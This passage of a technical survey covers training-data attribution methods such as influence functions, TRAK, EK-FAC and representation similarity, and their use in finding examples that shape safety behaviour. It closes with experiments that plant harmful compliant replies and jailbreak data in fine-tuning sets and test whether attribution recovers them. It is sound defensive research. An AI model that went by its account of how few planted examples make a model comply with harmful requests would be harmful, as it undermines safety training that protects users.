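The rule was tested in six settings, from logistic regression on digits to a transformer that generates piano music. The λ it chose gave a much better LDS than no damping and was often close to the best value. The rule also worked for TRAK, although the analysis behind it was for a different formula. A simpler rule, which sets λ to a fixed percentile of the curvature values, did well in some settings and badly in others.

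Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's technical assumptions do not always hold. The rule covers only damping, and none of the six settings was a language model trained on text. The rule also chooses λ to improve the LDS, so its choice may not be best for finding the examples a curator would remove. But it needs no retraining, and a curator's realistic alternative is usually a default value from someone else's experiment.

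### Choosing the checkpoint

For most of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, the choice of checkpoint was among the settings that affected results most. The checkpoint after five epochs gave the best scores on handwritten digits but did poorly on CIFAR-2. Later checkpoints sometimes had a lower LDS than earlier ones, which is surprising because the influence formula assumes that training has converged. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible cause is that gradients shrink as the model fits its training data. If they shrink tenfold, the empirical Fisher shrinks a hundredfold, and an unchanged λ becomes a hundred times larger relative to it.

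By contrast, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that the LDS rose as training went from 10 to 100 to 1,000 epochs and then levelled off. The differences between curvature approximations also narrowed late in training. The last checkpoint is therefore a reasonable default, but it may not always be the best choice.

Picking one checkpoint is a bigger problem if an example's influence really changes during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer linear network to predict the features of animals and plants. The network learned to separate animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example improved the network's predictions for the sparrow while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but worsened them once it was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining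 without the dog showed the same reversal. Removing an example only while its influence was greatest also changed the loss more than removing it at other times.

They found similar reversals in Pythia language models, using the Bayesian scores of Kreer and colleagues. Very early in training, learning from opening delimiters, such as brackets, helped the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. Soon afterwards, both effects became harmful. They did not check the reversals in these language models by retraining without the data.

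TracIn and LESS add scores over several checkpoints, so an example that helps early and hurts later can end up with a total near zero. That may be about right for a curator who will delete the example from the whole run, but it would be misleading for one who could drop it from only the last stage of training. All of these models learned from scratch, and examples may switch between helping and hurting less often in a short safety fine-tuning run. A curator can get some idea of how often this happens by ranking the data at two checkpoints and comparing the results.

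### A benchmark with known sources

An LDS measures how well a method does but gives little indication of why it fails. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CATT to investigate these failures. They invented facts that no pretrained model could know and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents stating them, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact.

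In one task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for every input. A language model wrote up to 50 documents per function, such as tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The test question uses wording that appears in none of the documents. In the other task, each fact is a rule that sends objects to one of two queues. For example, suitcases with a red strap might go to the Birch queue and all others to Cedar. The test questions use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

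If N documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that a method places in its top N. The main experiments used 50 facts, so a random ranking of the function documents would have a recall of 0.02 for any N.

As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Recall for the dot product of the gradients never exceeded 0.12. Yu and colleagues then added distractors, single lines that copy the test question's wording and end in the right value but describe a different function. With distractors, TRAK's recall was at most 0.01 and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found nearly all the right documents in every condition, because each function's name appears in both its documents and the question.

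Damping may have contributed to these failures. Yu and colleagues ran EK-FAC on CATT with damping of 10⁻¹², which is effectively none, because they judged that they had enough data to estimate its curvature factors well. For LoGra, they set the damping of each part of the network in proportion to its average curvature, since those averages differ by orders of magnitude and a single constant would outweigh the curvature in some parts and have no effect in others. Wang and colleagues' results make it worth testing EK-FAC on CATT with more damping. Damping does not affect the comparison of losses below, because it stayed the same across them.

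### Why cross-entropy silences confident tokens

Cross-entropy is the name of the usual training loss, −log p for a correct token with probability p. The alternative that Yu and colleagues tested is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). If p changes slightly, cross-entropy changes at the rate −1/p. The negative log-odds changes at the rate

−1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p)).

The ratio of the two rates is 1 − p. Both losses depend on the weights only through p and the other probabilities that make up the rest, and the same ratio carries over to the full gradients:

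∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) ∇(negative log-odds).

The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in length. The cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the other at p = 0.5 and a thousandth as long at p = 0.999. After successful fine-tuning, the model predicts the token that states the fact with high confidence, so that token contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient. Most of the gradient comes from tokens the model still predicts poorly, such as the arbitrary names of objects.

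The same thing happened in the earlier example with a = 1 and a + b = 3, where both gradients were zero even though removing an example and retraining from the start changed the model. A small gradient at the end of training can mean that the model learned nothing from an example, or that it has finished learning from it. The log-odds gradient restores weight to tokens with small loss gradients. But influence functions are derived using the gradient of the training loss, so using the log-odds gradient instead has to be justified by experiments.

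Researchers who study image generators had already found that the training loss can be a poor choice for attribution. Diffusion models learn to predict the noise in a corrupted image. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) got a higher LDS by using the squared size of the model's prediction instead of the loss, which leaves out the true noise, but had difficulty explaining why. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) points to random noise in the gradients of the standard loss, which takes a lot of averaging to remove.

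### Scoring only the top tokens

Even with the right loss, averaging token scores over a document can hide a few informative tokens. The function documents in CATT are about 240 tokens long. If five of those tokens score 10 and the rest score zero, the document averages 0.21. A 12-token distractor with one token that scores 3 and the rest zero averages 0.25, so it ranks higher. Yu and colleagues therefore score each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens.

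For the gradient dot product on one model, with 50 documents per function and distractors, recall was 0.01 when using cross-entropy and all tokens. Using only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, replacing cross-entropy with log-odds raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00. The table gives recall before and after both changes, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

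| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| LoGra | 0.08 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.74 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
| Representation similarity | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The repair helps much less with the routing rules. In one case it moved a correct document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12, by shifting the highest scores from the names of objects to the words for the queues. But EK-FAC still missed almost half the correct documents on average. A rule takes more words to state than a function's value, and the best number of tokens to keep was larger on this task. A curator working with a real dataset would have no known answers to help choose that number.

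### Finding the source and changing the model

Recall measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, but these may not be the documents whose removal changes the model, which are the ones a curator wants to find. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of removal on FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of 1.56 million training examples labeled with the facts they state. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter model and picked 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for those facts and retrained the model. They used up to eight seeds per removal and compared each retrained model with one trained on the full data.

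| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Share of labelled sources removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, cross-entropy | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 44 | 27% |
| Dot product, cross-entropy | 7 | 8% |
| Dot product, log-odds | 22 | 17% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 15 | 76% |
| All labelled sources | 9 | 100% |

Removing every example labelled as stating one of the facts lowered the score by only 9 points, while removing EK-FAC's selection, which contained about a quarter of those examples, lowered it by 44. This is evidence that gradients can pick up effects that a search of the text misses. The log-odds loss helped all three methods, which is good evidence for using it because the test involved retraining. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference in this test.

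With log-odds, the gradient-based selections also lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on other facts of the same kind, because the highest-ranked examples included ones that taught a general pattern of answering. A safety data filter could similarly remove a harmful behaviour but damage a useful one that depends on the same examples.

### From single facts to refusals

These repairs probably would not work as well for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. CATT tests one-token answers, but a model's tendency to refuse, flatter or give reckless advice shows up over whole replies. Yu and colleagues warn that document-level scores may be unreliable for tracing emergent misalignment if the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. If the evidence is spread out, keeping only the top tokens could make the ranking worse. Suppose one reply has 200 tokens that each score 0.1, and another has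 ten tokens that each score 0.5 and 190 that score zero. The first reply has four times the total score, but the second ranks higher if only each reply's top ten tokens are counted.

A little evidence suggests that the important tokens differ by type of target. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measured how much each token's probability changed when the model took training steps related to the target. The highlighted tokens formed descriptive phrases such as "centered on the city of Rome" for a factual target, and were features of first-person narration for a writing-style target. Each result is a single illustration, so the difference has not been measured.

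Many refusals open with nearly the same words, and a model trained on thousands of them predicts those words with great confidence. Cross-entropy gives these tokens little weight, whereas the log-odds loss would restore their weight in every refusal, whatever the request was about. That might help a curator find all the refusals, but it would be little use for finding the few that teach the model which requests to refuse and which to answer.

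Gradients respond strongly to the form of an answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote each of five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of letters, or structured data. Across eight models, the gradients of different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, compared with about zero for the same benchmark in different kinds of format. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the training examples that LESS selected for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the data it chose from.

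Kim and colleagues point out that matching the format can raise a benchmark score, so selecting data by format may still work. For safety data, the risk is that using refusals as the target set will select other short, apologetic replies, or that using harmful instructions will select numbered lists. Kim and colleagues measured gradients without a curvature correction. Correcting with the inverse Hessian may reduce the effect of format, because directions that many training examples share tend to have high curvature. If so, heavy damping would undo that reduction.

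The target set can counter some of this. A refusal rate cannot serve as the target f, because each reply either counts as a refusal or does not, which gives no useful gradient. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* faced the same problem with grammar, where accuracy on sentence pairs is also a count. It used a smooth loss based on how strongly the model prefers the correct sentence, which gives most weight to pairs where the preference is weak. It averaged within each type of sentence pair before averaging across types, so that types with many pairs did not dominate. A safety curator could similarly contrast a refusal with a compliant reply to the same request and weight each category of harm equally. If the two replies have a similar format, the contrast should cancel part of the format's effect, though nobody has tested this against retraining for refusals.

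### How far the methods agree

The choice of method would matter less if different methods gave similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, including a version of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set, and scored 1,000 random documents for each pair of model and dataset.

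Rank correlations between methods were mostly low, even within the gradient family. The average correlation between gradient similarity and a curvature-corrected method using the DataInf formula was negligible. Agreement between methods from different families was weak for every model tested.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. On this test, gradient similarity and the curvature-corrected method agreed well. Accuracies above 75% were common only between methods from the same family, and the only pairs from different families to exceed 65% matched a method based on shared words with one based on embeddings. They conclude that two methods can agree on the relative importance of examples even when their full rankings correlate poorly, and that a method that needs little compute may stand in for a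 more demanding one from the same family.

That conclusion is too optimistic for a curator, because the test fits a separate prediction rule for each target, and the rule can reverse the order of the method it uses. Two methods that rank the documents in opposite orders would therefore predict each other perfectly. When the only input is the difference between two scores, the accuracy is about (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, so an accuracy of 75% means that τ is about 0.5 or −0.5. If the accuracy is that high but the average correlation is close to zero, the two methods must agree in some cases and reverse each other in others. A curator who used the method that needs less compute would sometimes remove examples that the other method would keep.

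On the Tulu 3 data, even this kind of agreement was poor. Adam-adjusted gradients, which LESS uses, matched the curvature-corrected method with 56% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 11 to 20 points higher on the other datasets. Schoenegger and Roth also read the nearest neighbours of selected documents. Whether they used gradients, internal states or embeddings, refusals often appeared beside unrelated examples, such as statements of the model's knowledge cutoff or replies that information was missing. This fits the finding that gradients follow the form of an answer, since all of these are short replies that don't provide what the user asked for.

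The study involved no retraining, so low agreement does not show which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit the disagreement by picking the method that supports their claim about which data mattered. An honest curator could do much the same by accident if they tried several damping values, read the top examples and kept the setting whose examples looked most harmful. That procedure favours examples whose harm is visible in the text, which an LLM judge could have found without gradients. It is safer to fix the settings in advance, or to choose them by retraining a smaller model on a related behaviour.

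## Why adding up single scores can mislead when many examples are removed

An influence score estimates the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight, but a curator may delete thousands of examples at once. SafeTulu's curators deleted about 188,000. The usual way to predict the effect of deleting a set S is to add up the scores of its members:

predicted change in f = −(1/n) Σ score(z), summed over all z in S.

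If this additive assumption holds, the k examples with the highest scores are always the k whose removal weakens the behaviour most, so the curator only has to sort by score. The assumption can fail even when every single score is exact, because removing many examples is a large change and the effect of removing one example depends on which others remain.

### Removing a large share of the data

Suppose again that the model is a single weight that estimates a mean, now of n numbers with mean m. Removing a set S of k numbers changes the estimate by

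−Σ(x − m) / (n − k), summed over all x in S.

When k of n numbers are removed, the additive prediction for the change in the mean is only (n − k)/n times the true change, because it divides the removed numbers' total deviation from the mean by n instead of n − k. If a curator removes 250 of 1,000 numbers, and those 250 average 10 above the mean, the additive prediction is −2.5 and the true change is −3.33. With a quarter of the data removed, the prediction therefore understates the change by 25%.

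The error is the same for every set of 250, so sets of equal size are still ranked correctly, but sets of different sizes can be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose one set has 100 numbers that exceed the mean by 1,000 in total, and another has 500 that exceed it by 900. The additive predictions are −1.0 and −0.9, but the true changes are −1.11 and −1.8.

### Near-duplicates

Suppose two nearly identical examples teach the same behaviour, and one weight θ measures its strength. Each example has a loss of ½(θ − 1)², which pulls θ towards 1. The rest of the training adds a loss of 0.005θ², which pulls θ weakly towards 0. Training on everything gives θ = 2/2.01, or about 0.995.

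| Examples removed | Strength after retraining | Actual change | Change predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.990 | −0.0049 | −0.0025 |
| Both | 0 | −0.9950 | −0.0050 |

Either example alone can teach the behaviour almost fully, so removing one has almost no effect, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. Adding their individual scores underestimates the effect of removing both by a factor of 200. More accurate scores would not solve this, because even the exact leave-one-out effects add up to only −0.0099.

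Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derived the general rule for linear regression. Removing all c copies of an example has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one, where h is the example's leverage, its share of the curvature. In the example above, h is 0.498 and the ratio is 202. The ratio has no upper limit as ch approaches 1.

With 50 copies of the example, removing 49 would still leave the strength at 0.990, so a filter that missed one copy could have almost no effect. Real fine-tuning is probably less extreme, because a short run doesn't converge and a model learns a behaviour faster from 50 copies than from one. Still, a curator who removes an example should also remove its near-duplicates, whatever their scores. Redundancy may also help explain why TRAK found fewer of the right documents in the CATT benchmark when more documents stated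 the same fact.

### Rescaled influence functions

Both predictions fail because the influence formula ignores the curvature that the removed examples take with them. A Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining data instead:

Δ = H_rest⁻¹ Σ g(z), summed over all z in S,

where H_rest adds up the second derivatives of the remaining examples' losses. This is exact for a quadratic loss, so it gives the right answer in both examples. But it needs a new matrix inverse for every candidate set, and its predictions are not additive, so a curator cannot find the best set by sorting.

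*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, NeurIPS 2025) proposes a compromise that takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds up the results. For logistic regression and similar models, this means dividing each example's influence by 1 − h, the same leave-one-out correction that TRAK's derivation starts from. Computing h takes one product with an inverse Hessian that is already available, and the extra running time was negligible in all the paper's experiments.

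The correction matters most when a model has many weights relative to its training examples. In an unregularised linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of weights. For one of their datasets, a collection of 4,137 spam and ordinary emails, the model has 3,294 weights. Without regularisation, the average leverage would be 0.8, and the influence formula would understate the effect of removing a typical example about fivefold. A penalty on large weights reduces the leverages somewhat.

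Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regressions to fixed features of images, emails and sounds, then removed 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, either at random or in similar groups. The standard formula usually underestimated the effects of these removals, while the rescaled version stayed close to the results of refitting in nearly every case. They also planted mislabelled images in a training set and predicted the effect of removing each one. The standard formula again tended to underestimate it, which suggests that a curator who relied on that formula could overlook an unusual and harmful example.

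Rescaling fixes neither of the examples above. For the mean of 1,000 numbers, each leverage is only 0.001, so the prediction barely moves from −2.5. For the near-duplicates, rescaling gives the exact leave-one-out effects, but their sum is 100 times too small. The method's theory assumes that different examples have nearly unrelated gradients and curvature, and near-duplicates violate this assumption. All the experiments used convex models, so they are weak evidence about language models.

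In a later paper, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), the same two researchers multiply the rescaled prediction by n/(n − k), the factor missing from the mean example. For large random removals in two logistic regressions, this made the predictions about as accurate as a Newton step. Dividing by 1 − h can change the ranking of examples, but multiplying by n/(n − k) can't, because the factor is the same for every set of size k. It therefore improves the predicted size of a change without affecting which examples a curator removes.

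### Finding the most influential set

To find the k examples whose removal together has the largest effect, a curator would have to compare every set of k examples. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 examples from 100, and checking them at a microsecond each would take 200 days.

For a regression with one coefficient of interest, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, avoid this search. They write the fall in the coefficient exactly as

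W(S) / G(S),

where W(S) adds up a contribution w from each removed example and G(S) is the curvature that remains. Suppose the total curvature is 10. Examples A1 and A2 each have w = 3 and curvature 0.1, examples B1 and B2 each have w = 1.5 and curvature 4, and all the others have negative contributions. Removing A1 alone lowers the coefficient by 0.30, and removing B1 alone lowers it by 0.25.

| Way of choosing two examples | Pair chosen | Fall in the coefficient |
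|---|---|---|
| Take the two largest single effects | A1, A2 | 0.61 |
| Remove the largest, refit, remove the next largest | A1, B1 | 0.76 |
| Compare all pairs | B1, B2 | 1.50 |

Removing either B example alone changes the coefficient little because the other B example keeps it nearly the same. Sorting by single scores therefore misses the effect of removing both. Refitting after the first removal helps, but by then the procedure has already chosen A1 and cannot undo that choice.

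Konrad and Kuschnig's algorithm starts with a guess for η, ranks the examples by w + η × curvature, takes the top k and uses their W/G as the next η. It repeats this until the set stops changing. Starting from η = 0, it first picks A1 and A2, which gives η = 0.61. The B examples then score 3.9 and the A examples 3.1, so it switches to B1 and B2 and stops there. In under 0.2 seconds, it found the best 100,000 points to remove from a dataset of a million.

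The exact method was applied to seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). In two trials, removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Removing observations one at a time and refitting after each removal often gave about the right size of effect but picked the wrong set of observations. When used to push the Mongolian trial's estimate in one direction, it continued to give much worse results than the exact method as more observations were removed. The exact method works only for problems with this ratio form, so a curator cannot use it on a language model.

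Hu and colleagues proved that sorting examples by their individual effects can fail in ordinary linear regression, even when those effects are exact. Besides the amplification that occurs with duplicates, they describe cancellation, in which two examples each have a large effect but removing both does less than removing one. Refitting the model after each removal can solve this. In their tests on two regressions and a small neural network, refitting produced larger effects on average than sorting did at every set size.

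Refitting a large model after every removal is not feasible. For 188,000 removals from the Tulu 3 data, it would take about 36 million GPU-hours. A curator could instead remove the data in ten batches and rescore after each, which would take ten fine-tuning runs. This would catch some interactions between examples, but it could still miss a group whose members all look unimportant at the start.

### What a group's total hides

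A group's scores can add up to nearly zero because every member has little effect or because large effects cancel out. In *Groups Don't Move as One* (October 2026), Choi, Heo and colleagues try to recover the information lost in the sum. They treat each example's predicted change to the weights as a point. The standard group estimate corresponds to the centre of these points and ignores how widely they are spread.

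The method splits the group into two clusters and computes a predicted change for each. It then finds the best weight for each cluster, using a formula that accounts for the curvature of the removed examples. In the mean example, that curvature term alone supplies the missing factor of n/(n − k).

Choi and colleagues tested a logistic regression on images of dogs and fish, a small network on handwritten digits, and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each model, they removed 100 random groups of training examples and predicted the change in loss on 100 test images. Each group contained 30% of the training data for the logistic regression, 10% for the small network and 1% for the ResNet. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a rank correlation, penalises predictions of the wrong size. The correction with a single weight for the whole group gave a higher R² than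 the standard sum on all three models. Using two clusters raised the median R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for the logistic regression and from 0.965 to 0.975 for the ResNet. Groups with more widely spread scores tended to have larger errors.

These gains matter less to a curator than they appear to, because the standard sum already ranked the groups accurately. The test also compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response instead of actual retraining, so it left out most of the ways in which retraining differs from an influence estimate. Finally, the groups were random, whereas the examples at the top of a ranking all have positive scores and cannot cancel out on the target behaviour. They could still have opposing effects on other behaviours, which a score for one target would not measure.

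### Redundancy in data chosen for training

Interactions also matter when a curator uses scores to choose which examples to keep. Near-duplicates of a useful example all score highly, but adding a second copy may contribute little. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a penalty for this overlap. If ℓ is the target's loss, they estimate the change from adding a set S as

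−(1/n) ∇ℓᵀu + (1/2n²) uᵀH_ℓ u, with u = Σ H⁻¹g(z) over all z in S.

The first term is the usual sum of scores, and H_ℓ in the second is the curvature of the target's loss. The second term is usually larger when the examples push the weights in similar directions. The method picks one example at a time and penalises each candidate for its overlap with those already chosen. *GRASP* (2026) uses a similar penalty for pretraining data.

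On groups of similar examples in six small experiments, the extra term raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67. Heo and colleagues then chose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Choosing by the plain sum of scores averaged 57.3, worse than random choice at 63.0. LESS averaged 61.2, and the method with the overlap penalty averaged 66.9. On school mathematics problems, the plain sum scored 19 and random choice 47. Because the plain version differed only in lacking the penalty, this is good evidence that redundancy caused much of the damage, although none of the tasks measured safety.

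The penalty would not help with the near-duplicates in the earlier example. It corrects for curvature in the target, but the error in that case comes from the curvature lost when the examples are removed.

### Why group effects can be easier to rank

One advantage of large removals is that their effects are easier to distinguish from training noise. Suppose removing one example changes a behaviour by a hundredth of the standard deviation between training runs. A tester would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If 1,000 such examples have effects that add up, removing them all shifts the behaviour by ten standard deviations, which is obvious from one run with them and one without. Independent errors in the scores also partly cancel when the scores are added, but errors shared by all the scores do not.

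Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that additive predictions can rank large groups very well. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Many groups consisted of similar or high-scoring examples, for which they expected the predictions to be least accurate. The predictions were often far too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99.

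Part of this agreement probably comes from the range of group sizes, since removing 25% of the data usually has a larger effect than removing 0.25%. The models were all logistic regressions or their multi-class equivalent. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the relationship does not hold. A method can also rank 1,700 groups correctly without finding the set that a curator should remove, which is a harder task.

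For deep networks, even MAGIC's scores become less accurate as more examples are removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 when 1% of the data was removed, and 0.78 when 5% was removed. A high-scoring set is more likely than a random one to contain near-duplicates, so the effect of removing it is probably even harder to predict.

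## Finding harmful examples hidden in fine-tuning data

Researchers can test an attribution method by mixing examples they know to be harmful into benign fine-tuning data. They train a model on the mixture, score every example against a target set of harmful prompts and replies, and count how many of the planted examples rank near the top. This takes much less computation than checking the predicted effect of removing examples, which requires retraining the model.

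### Precision, recall and rarity

A filter flags everything above some cut-off in the ranking. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful examples that it flags. Lowering the cut-off raises recall but usually reduces precision.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines all possible cut-offs in one number. A common way to calculate it is to average the precision at each harmful example in the ranking. If the three harmful examples in a dataset are in positions 1, 3 and 8, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/8, and the AUPRC is 0.68. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the harmful share of the data, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance when half the examples are harmful, but fifty times the chance level when one in 100 is.

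When harmful examples are rare, even a low false-alarm rate greatly lowers precision. Suppose a filter flags 90% of harmful examples and 1% of benign ones. The last row of the table uses a dataset the size of the Tulu 3 fine-tuning set.

| Harmful examples | Benign examples | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
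| 100 | 939,244 | 90 | 9,392 | 0.9% |

Recall is 90% in every row. Other measures that don't depend on how rare harmful examples are would also stay the same, such as the probability that a random harmful example outscores a random benign one. A curator may not mind the low precision in the last row, because filtering removes only 1% of the benign data. But it is a problem if that 1% includes the examples that teach the model to refuse.

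### An early failure with 20 harmful examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, took 20 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and had a small model without safety training write compliant replies. They mixed these with 20, 60 or 230 benign instructions and fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. (Their text gives different counts for the two larger mixtures, but 230 matches the harmful share of 8% that they state.)

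After training on the largest mixture, Llama 2 complied with 90% of the remaining AdvBench requests, compared with 0.5% after training on benign examples alone. The 20 harmful examples, as a group, clearly caused this behaviour, so their labels provide unusually good ground truth for testing attribution methods.

For each harmful test prompt, Li and colleagues ranked the training examples by several methods. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was harmful. Coverage is the share of the 20 harmful examples that appeared in the top 20, so here it equals both precision and recall.

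| Model | Harmful share | LiSSA accuracy | LiSSA coverage | Representation similarity accuracy | Representation similarity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 97.5% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 0.3% | 14.3% | 97.7% | 51.3% |
| Mistral | 50% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Mistral | 25% | 35.0% | 27.0% | 98.3% | 47.9% |
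| Mistral | 8% | 21.2% | 10.8% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

A random ranking would give coverage equal to the harmful share of the data, so LiSSA did poorly even when half the examples were harmful. On Llama 2, its coverage was 1.3 times chance at that share and 1.8 times chance at 8%. Its low coverage after benign examples were added therefore mostly reflects a ranking that was already weak.

LiSSA's accuracy was only 0.3%, although a random ranking would put a harmful example first 8% of the time. One or a few benign examples probably came first for nearly every prompt, since noise cannot explain a result so far below chance. For a target reply explaining how to commit insider trading, LiSSA's top example was an explanation of linear regression. All three gradient-based methods in the test scored examples using dot products, with or without a curvature correction, and a dot product gives an example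 with a long gradient a large score against many different targets.

LiSSA's results were also almost identical to those of the plain dot product in most settings. This suggests that the curvature correction had little effect, which could result from heavy damping or too few solver steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence against these implementations but weaker evidence against the influence formula. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the inverse-Hessian calculation, uncertain convergence, and the fact that changing the weights need not change behaviour, but the planted test alone cannot separate these causes.

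Representation similarity did far better, but its near-perfect accuracy overstates how many harmful examples it finds. On Mistral, at the lowest harmful share, the top 20 examples for an average prompt included about three of the 20 harmful ones, so a curator who deleted the top 20 would leave about 17 harmful examples in the data. Averaging the scores over many target prompts, as curators usually do, might find more.

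### Diluted signals and the choice of target

As with the documents in the CATT benchmark, long harmful replies can be hard to recover because many uninformative tokens dilute the few that matter. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (ICML 2026) distinguishes the critical tokens that make a text unsafe from the neutral ones needed for fluent sentences.

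Suppose each token adds one vector to a reply's representation. The vectors for harmful tokens all point in one direction, and those for neutral tokens all point at right angles to it. The target reply has 20 harmful tokens and 180 neutral ones. A benign reply of 200 neutral tokens has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the target. A short harmful reply, with 20 tokens of each kind, has a similarity of only 0.78, so it ranks below the benign one. Without the neutral tokens, the similarities would be 0 for the benign reply and 1 for the harmful one.

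The ICML paper's method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces the contribution of neutral tokens in both the training examples and the targets. In tests on jailbreak data and gender bias, it beat existing detectors, mostly safety classifiers. An earlier 2025 version of the paper reported that gradient similarity beat safety classifiers by up to 7.5% in detecting jailbreak data.

Whole harmful replies from the model were too diluted to serve as targets for that earlier method, so a classifier and human reviewers had to supply a small set of clearly unsafe examples before it could find more like them. This is useful when a classifier catches only some of the harmful data, but if no classifier covers a kind of harm, people would have to find the first examples themselves. The size of the method's advantage is also uncertain, because the stated share of unsafe data does not match the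 example counts, and the test sets hold only 20 to 30 prompts, so one reply can shift a measured rate by three to five percentage points.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of target matters. Their benchmark covers selecting training data, tracing facts, and filtering toxic or biased examples. On the selection task, using LESS to choose 5% of 200,000 Tulu 3 examples gave benchmark scores no better than choosing at random. For the filtering task, they hid 66 to 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench among 10,000 ordinary chats, and used held-out examples from the same source as targets.

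With these held-out examples as targets, the cosine between gradients found the JailbreakBench examples perfectly in Pythia-1B, with an AUPRC of 1.000. When Jiao and colleagues used the model's own unsafe replies as targets instead, the AUPRC fell to 0.003. They blame noisy gradients, but a random ranking would score about 0.007. The lowest possible score is about 0.0035, so the unsafe examples must have been ranked near the bottom. Perhaps the model had learned to write in the style of the 10,000 chats, so its unsafe replies resembled those chats more than the JailbreakBench examples.

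If so, contrasting aligned answers with misaligned ones could help. Paulo and colleagues also used a model's own answers as targets, but they gave the two kinds opposite signs, which should cancel much of the shared style. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also describes attribution from parameter gradients as too noisy, and instead traces harmful content with gradients in the model's activation space.

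### Refusals that resemble harmful data

Ordinary chats are easy to distinguish from replies to harmful requests. Harmful examples are harder to find in safety training data, because it contains many harmful requests followed by refusals. Jiao and colleagues call their first setting homogeneous. In their second, heterogeneous setting, they added 66 to 121 such refusals to the benign data. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over the three sources of unsafe examples.

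| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, chats only | Llama 3.2 1B, refusals added | Llama 3.1 8B, chats only | Llama 3.1 8B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 | – | – |
| DataInf | 0.55 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Gradient dot product | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

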